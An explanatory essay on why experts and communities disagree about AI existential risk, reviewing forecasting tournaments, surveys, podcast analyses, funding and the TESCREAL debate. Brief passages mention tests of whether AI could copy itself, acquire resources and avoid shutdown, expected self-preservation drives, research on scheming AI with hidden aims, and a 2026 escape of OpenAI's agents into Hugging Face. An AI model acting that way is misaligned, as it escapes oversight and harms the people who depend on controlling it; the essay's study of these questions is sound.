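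Real estimates have the same structure. In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get a risk of about 5 per cent by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four probabilities and collects experts' "guesstimates" of the total, which range from zero (LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Hinton and Christiano) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The values of the four probabilities are illustrative and were chosen to fit those totals, so they show how such numbers could arise, but not how the experts reached them.

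Estimates of p(doom) may not measure the same thing. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, but a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either figure could be quoted as his p(doom). Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential" for extinction, which would make the debate clearer, but the term would then not cover the permanent loss of human control.

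A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. CSET thinks that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance and recommends reporting both the lowest and highest probabilities. Ben's 0.1 per cent could mean that he has strong reasons to expect safety, or only that he hasn't been given strong reasons to expect danger.

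### What podcast guests disagreed about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the roots of disagreement in public statements by well-known people. They used 491 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of a podcast in which the AI researcher Lex Fridman typically interviews guests for two or three hours.

Two language models worked separately through each guest's remarks about AI, and a third compared their results and made the final choice. For every conclusion, the models listed the premises behind it and sorted them into five kinds:

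- Facts, such as Yampolskiy's premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.
- Forecasts, such as LeCun's that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them.
- Causal beliefs, such as LeCun's that those assistants will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
- Definitions, such as Yampolskiy's that controlling a superintelligence for ever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine".
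- Evaluations, such as the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's that real human company is preferable to a machine's.

The analysis produced 1,943 conclusions. About three quarters relied on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to infer. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their evaluations unsaid but only 9 per cent of their facts, so counting only spoken premises would have missed many values.

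The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. Where two conclusions contradicted each other, the researchers used the models to look for the premises the speakers disagreed about, and to separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root one. The table shows what share of the root disagreements was about each kind of premise, with that kind's share of all premises in brackets. The bracketed figure is what one would expect if people disagreed about every kind equally often.

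| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluations | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

Definitions make up the small remainder. (The 33 per cent for relationships may be a share of all disagreements, including those that depend on others.)

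Two thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk concern causal beliefs and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AIs could repair the damage done by a bad one. LeCun points to the history of countermeasures, and Yampolskiy replies that humanity could not try again after extinction.

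Disputes about relationships relied more on values and definitions, though causal beliefs were still the largest source of disagreement. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, told Fridman that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman doubts that comfort from a machine is the kind worth having, so his objection doesn't depend on whether she is right. Koçak and colleagues had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on this topic, and the extra weight of values and definitions was not statistically significant.

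Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. Their check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements, where the categories overlap. For example, one question was whether we can learn anything from past countermeasures about risks that people can't recover from. The models classed it as factual, but it could as easily be a forecast.

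Fridman's guests are scientists, founders and other prominent people, so the results describe famous advocates better than they describe members of LessWrong or r/LocalLLaMA. The three topics did not include the concentration of power, which many open-source developers feared most. The researchers also compared people only within a topic, so they would miss the disagreement about priorities between a guest who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to worry about and one who thinks it is the only thing.

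### Eight weeks of argument

If people mostly disagree about forecasts, a long and fair discussion might reduce the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not understood the argument.

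In April and May 2023 the institute therefore paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. The worried group came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruist community. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

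Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
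| AI outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI at some point in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The groups hardly converged. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, rather than the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's views well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

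The sceptics and the worried group agreed almost exactly that very capable AI was coming this century. The sceptics thought it would take much longer for AI to surpass people at everything, and doubted that anything could easily kill everyone. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The two groups therefore differed about what counts as good evidence, which does not fit neatly among facts, forecasts or values.

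The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would. The 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023.

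A group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly and argued politely, can't represent whole communities. Most of the sceptics were generalists and all of the worried group were specialists, so the comparison can't separate differences of opinion from differences of profession. Forecasters' records also come mostly from questions resolved within two years. Later results did not show which group to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

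Some sceptics were concerned about catastrophe even though they thought it unlikely. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. People can therefore disagree widely about p(doom) and still support the same policies.

### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the argument?

Another possible explanation is that many sceptics have never properly encountered the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their knowledge of technical terms and their agreement with nine statements drawn from common objections to AI safety.

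Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. These are mostly causal beliefs and forecasts, which fits the podcast results. They also correlated with opinions about policy. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people could switch off a misbehaving system, while those who never wanted it tended to disagree.

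Respondents in different clusters still shared some views. Some 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. But 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so many respondents must have believed that the risks were overstated but still deserved researchers' concern.

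About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Reading about alignment may make people worry, but worry may also lead them to read about it. The AI safety researchers in the sample were both worried and well read, and most came through the fellowship that funded the survey. There were very few of them, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven people answered.

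Field also tested the idea by giving each participant one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The forecasters' project was a much stronger one, and its sceptics hardly changed their views after spending a median of 80 hours on it.

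### Where values make the difference

Values matter most when reducing one danger increases another. In another invented example, two people agree that publishing the weights of powerful models would leave a 6 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that keeping the weights closed would change those figures to 4 and 6 per cent. If one of them thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, publishing is better, because the total risk is 9 per cent against 10. If the other thinks a takeover is twice as bad, keeping the weights closed is better, because the weighted total is 14 against 15. A rationalist and an open-source developer could argue about the probabilities for years without noticing that they really disagreed about how bad each outcome would be. The forecasts would have to be this closely balanced, though, and in practice the two sides usually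 disagree about them as well.

Some disagreements are about values, so better forecasts would not resolve them. Several founders of e/acc felt no special loyalty to biological life, while Buterin disliked the idea of humans living as pets, even under a kind superintelligence.

Other disputes sound like disagreements about values but depend on claims about cause and effect. Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, rewrote this complaint as a formal argument, which depends on the premise that such talk has particular effects, such as attracting investment or letting technology executives dominate policy debates. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry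 about extinction. They add that even if the talk had attracted money, some of it could have gone to reducing present harms. The critics could still be right about their own priorities, but they would need evidence of a distraction to blame the other side for causing one.

### More than two positions

Bristow and colleagues argue that people disagree about both forecasts and values, and that those who disagree about one may agree about the other. They see the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, because it affects how urgent everything else seems. But they think the groups would still have different priorities if they agreed on the probability, because safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear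 the heaviest burdens.

They then list nine disputed questions that don't reduce to this divide, including whether intelligence can be measured, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether anyone can steer a technology's course, how much control individuals should have over AI systems, and whether open models are dangerous. If each question had only a yes and a no answer, there would be 512 possible combinations, and a two-camp scheme would describe only two. Opinions also cut across party politics, since some people on the left and some on the right take uncontrollable AI seriously.

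This counting exaggerates the variety of views because, as Bristow and colleagues acknowledge, people's answers to one question often predict their answers to others. Field's clusters are evidence of this. But nearly all of Field's statements were about whether AI is dangerous or controllable, and answers to a questionnaire about one danger will tend to fall along a single scale. One respondent did not fit this scale, writing that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

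AI safety experts also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the scenario of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, the gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions, which are closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety and could not interview anyone from MIRI, where belief in a takeover is probably strongest, so the sample may overstate the disagreement.

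*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers wrote more about risks from future capabilities. Both wrote about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance. The comparison used titles and abstracts, which are better evidence of what researchers study than of what they believe.

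Bristow and colleagues want more people to disagree openly with their own side. Their examples include safety researchers who tell their colleagues to stop talking about p(doom), which critics call subjective and alarmist. The number does encourage people to argue about the overall probability of catastrophe. But if people dropped it without saying which steps in the argument they doubted, they would lose one of the few ways to find out why they disagree.

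## Why do positions cluster by community?

Fear of misaligned AI is common on LessWrong and rare among accelerationists, and open-source groups have campaigned much more against monopoly than against extinction. If people differed only in how they weighed the same evidence, every community would contain a similar mixture of worried and unworried members. There are five competing explanations for the clustering. They can all be partly true, but each has testable consequences.

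| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Selection: people join and stay where they already agree | Newcomers arrive with the community's view, and people who disagree leave sooner |
| Persuasion inside the group | The same people give different answers after a few years as members |
| Platform rules and shared reading | People who use similar sites and read similar things come to hold similar views |
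| Money and careers | Views change when the funding does |
| Definition against a rival | A group takes its position from its opponents, and may reverse it when they do |

### Joining, leaving and changing one's mind

Selection explains nearly all of the clustering in e/acc. People joined by adding the label to their Twitter profiles, so most of them already opposed slowing AI. Selection explains less about effective altruism, because Hurford and Barnett found signs that most newcomers arrived interested in global poverty. Either members became worried about AI after joining, or members who weren't worried left.

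Surveys of current members miss the people who leave, so departures can look like persuasion. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 members, 300 worry about AI. Each year, 10 per cent of the worried members and 40 per cent of the others leave, while nobody joins or changes their mind. After two years, the worried share has risen from 30 to about 49 per cent.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
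|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After one year | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| After two years | 243 | 252 | 49% |
| After three years | 219 | 151 | 59% |

Suppose a researcher compares the 370 people who remain after three years with newcomers who hold the same mix of views as the original members. The 370 would presumably call themselves highly engaged. About 59 per cent of them worry about AI, compared with 30 per cent of the newcomers. The researcher might conclude that time in the community makes people worry, even though no one in this example changed their mind.

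Persuasion could produce the same figure. If nobody left and about 16 per cent of the members who were still unworried became worried each year, 59 per cent would be worried after three years. A survey of current opinions would give the same result in both communities. They would differ only in size (370 members where people left, 1,000 where they were persuaded) and in what each person had thought at the start.

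A difference in views between more and less engaged members can't by itself prove persuasion. In the 2020 EA Survey, for example, Moss and Schmiess found that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* illustrates the problem with imaginary "jazzy" people, who turn out to be unusually engaged. Being jazzy may make people engaged, or jazzy people may answer the survey only while they are engaged, while everyone else answers regardless. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by checking earlier data to see who dropped out, and they already have some evidence that dropout rates differ between groups.

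How much of the real gap could leaving explain? In 2022, 47 per cent of highly engaged effective altruists gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, against 26 per cent of the less engaged. Estimates of how many members remain after four or five years vary widely:

- 16 per cent, from email addresses, which people may simply have changed
- about 60 per cent, from repeated surveys
- 74 per cent, extrapolated from a single year

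If the middle estimate is right and newcomers resemble the less engaged members of 2022, longtermists would make up 43 per cent of those remaining if every longtermist stayed, slightly below the real figure. If 80 per cent of them stayed, they would make up about 35 per cent. Departures would therefore explain only part of the gap. Some unconvinced members may also stay but lose interest. A survey would then count them as less engaged, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their views.

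Evidence is missing on whether people who worry about AI stay in a community longer than people who don't. *More empirical data on value drift* (2020) reviews several samples and concludes that highly engaged members drop out less often than its writer had thought. In the small, informal sample behind *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, about 30 per cent of the more dedicated members had drifted away, compared with about 60 per cent of the others. The writer warns that the sample probably understates drift, because people tend to lose touch with friends who leave. Neither comparison separates members by the cause they favour.

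Comparisons between years have a similar problem. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* could not determine whether veterans or new recruits had moved climate change ahead of AI risk. The effect of engagement on the trend is easier to estimate. Highly engaged people made up 44 per cent of respondents in 2019 and 55 per cent in 2022. The share who favoured only longtermist causes was 21 percentage points higher among them than among other respondents, so this shift would raise the overall share by about two points. Support for reducing AI risk rose among both more and less engaged members, so the change in engagement explains little of the rise.

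Better evidence of persuasion comes from people who took the survey more than once. Hurford and Barnett reported that, among 2017 respondents who could be matched to their earlier answers, more had changed their minds about AI than about global poverty. They still suspected that longtime members cared less about poverty because of dispositions those members had before joining. Both may be true, since a movement can attract people who are receptive to an argument and then persuade them of it.

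Friendship may matter as much as argument. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study of how the AI safety field grew, told Hendrix (2024) in an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that she had met people in effective altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Such people hear one side's arguments from friends for years, so they have far more opportunity to be persuaded than the sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks with strangers. But their example also shows that people can enjoy a community without adopting all its beliefs.

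### Rules and reading lists

Platform rules could produce agreement without anyone intending it. LessWrong gives established members' votes more weight, and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only people who have won the trust of existing members. Researchers usually earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong, and having a job in alignment is not enough. If such rules shape opinion, changing them should change what people write. LessWrong tightened its moderation in 2023, but ChatGPT had arrived a few months earlier, so nobody can isolate the effect of the tighter moderation.

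Shared reading is easier to observe. One software developer collected links posted on the EA Forum, LessWrong, Twitter and Substack, and ranked the sites that dealt with AI. OpenAI's site came first, followed by Hugging Face and Anthropic. By a generous count, 17 of the top 30 sites belonged to rationalists, effective altruists or organisations that work on AI risk. They included the Alignment Forum, Joe Carlsmith's site, Open Philanthropy, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, both of Scott Alexander's blogs and the Future of Life Institute. Another eight belonged to AI companies. No site belonging to a16z, Mozilla or a cryptocurrency publication made the list.

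The method partly guaranteed this appearance of a shared reading list. Two of the four sources were the rationalists' and effective altruists' own forums. For Twitter, the developer chose about 50 accounts by hand and added others by tracing who followed whom, leaving out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. A search that begins with one community's favourites will tend to return them. The ranking also pooled all four sources, so it can't show that different communities read different things. To test the explanation, researchers would need a separate list for each community and evidence that people read the sites before they formed their views.

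The developer also had an AI model summarise the opinions of about 740 Twitter accounts from some 400,000 tweets, and then grouped the accounts by opinion. The five groups were:

- people who want to build AGI safely through testing and institutions
- people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone
- people who want to scale models up as fast as they can
- open-source advocates
- sceptics who think language models won't lead to AGI

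Open-source advocates formed a group of their own, as the community explanation would suggest. But rationalists and effective altruists could fall into either of the first two groups, and cryptocurrency had no group at all. (Any procedure that sorts people into groups will find some, so the number five means little.)

A companion study of Bluesky and Truth Social is more informative about platforms, because neither site is about AI. Both offer short public posts and have roughly 2 million daily users, many of whom left Twitter for political reasons, but Bluesky leans left and Truth Social leans right. An AI model extracted claims from 10,000 posts about AI on each site and rated 64 per cent of those on Bluesky "very negative", against 15 per cent on Truth Social. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and mocked fears of superintelligence, while some people on Truth Social cited Yudkowsky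 in good faith.

The Truth Social sample was smaller, and the model sometimes missed sarcasm, but a difference this large between two sites with similar designs suggests that who uses a site matters more than its format. Users had chosen the sites for their politics, and they either already shared a view of AI or came to share one there. Users of both sites distrusted technology billionaires and feared AI surveillance, so the fear of concentrated power extended well beyond open-source developers.

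### What money can buy

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Donors close to effective altruism also fund much of the training of new alignment researchers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Funders and researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends, colleagues or couples. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* warns of a bubble in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

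Money clearly affects what people study. Many young researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations happen inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and allied grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, wrote in 2024 that academics had joined in because there was free pizza, students needed advisers, and funders needed people to fund.

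It is harder to show that money changes what people believe. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to get out of a semester's teaching and saw it as an ordinary grant. Effective altruists did not become less worried about AI when the fund collapsed. Some employees of AI companies backed SB 1047 against their employers' position. Inside the companies, though, money can push opinion toward optimism about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

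Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its funding leaves room for criticism. But a funder can more easily tolerate a call for the field to win outsiders' trust than a call to close the field down.

Academics outside the field helped to isolate alignment researchers. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Peer review is also slow for a subject that changes every few months. When Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write papers for them, and were too busy.

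In an isolated community, a weak claim can survive longer. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI, meaning systems that pursue hidden aims, with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago. In both cases a small circle hoped or feared to find something humanlike, and in the ape studies they read too much into what they saw. Isolation can explain how a community keeps a belief, right or wrong, but not why its first members adopted it. The grants do not explain that either, since Yudkowsky's fears are much older.

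### Taking sides against someone

Accelerationists, whose name parodies effective altruism, are the best example of a community that formed against a rival. They cheered Sam Altman's return to OpenAI even though he had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, so his opponents' links to effective altruism seem to have mattered more to them than his stated opinion.

People can also adopt their critics' labels as a sign of group identity. Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, adapting "TESCREAL", a term two critics coined for an ideology they consider dangerous.

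Sharing an opponent did not give communities the same views. Open-source developers and accelerationists both fought SB 1047, but few accelerationists would accept LAION's plan for a public research centre. Rationalists had settled on their main fear years before anyone organised against them. Rivalry can harden a position and give people insults to use, but for most of these communities it came too late to have created their positions.

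### One family of ideas?

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, critics who coined the term "TESCREAL", explain the argument over AI by its intellectual ancestry. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to remake human beings), Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform everything), cosmism (the hope that minds merged with machines will spread through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

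Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023) argues that the TESCREAL movements grew out of one another, share many members and look forward to the same future, in which trillions of "posthumans" live among the stars. In the movements' view, AGI is the fastest way to reach that future and also the thing most likely to ruin it. Torres therefore sees people who fear extinction and people who want to accelerate AI as sharing one worldview and differing mainly over how likely disaster is. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics.

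There is good evidence for part of this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on the Extropian mailing list, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Torres told Hendrix that two of DeepMind's founders moved in these circles before they started the company, and that Google saw a chance of profit only later. Profit therefore can't fully explain why anyone set out to build AGI. Torres also thinks that hardly anyone would be discussing AGI now without these ideologies. That is hard to test, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about machines surpassing people decades before the Extropians.

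Common ancestry only partly explains the clusters. It can't explain why groups that share it differ. Max More and Yudkowsky, for example, were both Extropians, yet they quarreled. It also doesn't account for open-source developers and most of the wider technology world, who don't share that ancestry.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most people, including that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange. A medieval peasant would probably also think Republicans and Democrats agree about a great deal, but their shared belief in elections does not explain how they vote. Brennan also complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as holding them all, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs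 LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists, although he has never met one.

Brennan wrote for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. The beliefs go together more than Brennan suggests, as the 2022 EA Survey showed for concern about AI, longtermism and digital minds. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) harshly criticises the same movements but concedes that neither effective altruism nor the study of existential risk is monolithic.

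Torres's definition is also a problem because it counts anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies as a TESCREAList. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so every longtermist in the movement qualifies, and the overlap is partly built into the term. Torres also applies the term to Buterin, although the acronym doesn't cover his fear of powerful central authorities.

### Hope, despair and hidden assumptions

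The anthropologist Beth Singler interprets the same division without relying on ancestry. In a 2018 lecture, she used two groups to illustrate "existential hope" and "existential despair". Her example of hope was a philosophical society that held a transhumanist conference at a British university. One speaker said that humanity had a strong duty to abolish unpleasant experience, and that technology could make people happier from birth. When the discussion turned to life beyond Earth, speakers treated Earth as disposable. Her example of despair was LessWrong, where she read discussions without joining in and found people who feared that machines would dominate humanity.

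Singler sees both hope and despair about AI as forms of apocalyptic thinking. In its original religious sense, an apocalypse is good news for the faithful, because God defeats the oppressors and remakes the world without suffering. Stories about AI can offer the same hope, with evolution or technological progress in a role like God's. On this view, hope and despair are closely related, since both begin with anxiety about the present and expect a sudden break.

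This explains well why accelerationists and rationalists can sound so alike, but not why a person ends up in one group rather than the other. Background doesn't separate them either, since most people at the conference were young white men studying philosophy or scientific subjects, and LessWrong's users were much the same. The evidence comes from two settings, one of them a conference with about 60 people. The resemblance to religion, like Maciej Cegłowski's comparison to a cult with robes and a compound, doesn't settle whether the forecast is true.

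Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for assumptions that writers on existential risk share without stating. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 records, and cut these to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of the three researchers read each one. They reported several habits of thought:

- Many papers define AI by comparing it with people, as if the two were competitors.
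- A considerable share assume that AI will become conscious, sentient or autonomous.
- Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common, and give speculation an air of precision.
- Almost none discuss the companies, chips, money and politics on which AI depends.

The last finding is the most relevant to the clusters. Someone who pictures AI as a lone agent will ask whether it can escape, while someone who pictures it as a product will ask who owns it. If each community's reading starts from one of these pictures, its members will agree on what the problem is before they debate it. Shared reading could plausibly work this way, but Bareis and colleagues looked at only one side. Similar papers by open-source advocates might omit misaligned systems just as consistently.

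They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible risks that deserve priority, but they wrote that before the 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents. Their sample also leaves out the books, blogs and forums where most of this debate took place, and they acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. The assumption about consciousness weakens the papers that make it, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on it.

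Their introduction repeats the main fault of the TESCREAL label. They say that Andreessen's ties to JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen had spent 2023 ridiculing that agenda, and his allies wanted the opposite policies.

### People who changed sides

People who moved between communities make good test cases because their opinions and surroundings did not always change together. Persuasion explains Holden Karnofsky's change of mind about AI between 2012 and 2016 much more easily than money does, because he was giving out the grants.

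In the invented community of 1,000 members, changes of mind and selection were alternative explanations, but in real communities a change of mind often leads to selection. For example, Connor Leahy of EleutherAI grew more worried about catastrophe and started Conjecture, so a survey of EleutherAI would no longer include him.

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, still saw little risk from AGI when the pause letter appeared about 15 years later. Shared reading and long acquaintance evidently don't always lead people to agree about AI risk.

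Torres worked within longtermism for ten years, often on AI safety, before becoming one of its fiercest critics. Torres still expects advanced technology to cause a global catastrophe if it keeps developing at its present rate, and Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky's position is similar, although the two disagree about nearly everything else, so people can support the same policy without sharing an ideology.

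These four people are well known partly because their paths are unusual, so their cases are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually does. Together with the surveys, they suggest that selection and persuasion best explain the views of rationalists and effective altruists, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. Rivalry best explains the views of accelerationists. Funding determines which views get researchers, offices and an audience, but it explains less well why people hold them. Platform rules and shared reading probably contribute too, but hardly anyone has tested their effects. Common origins help explain why several of these groups care so much about AGI, but do little to explain their quarrels.

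Open-source developers and cryptocurrency users most likely share positions on AI risk because their communities had already attracted people who distrusted central authority. Some had fought the state over encryption, and others had chosen money that no bank controls. When powerful AI arrived, many of them saw it as one more thing that somebody might monopolise. This explanation is based on the histories of prominent members, because no surveys have followed ordinary users in these communities over time.
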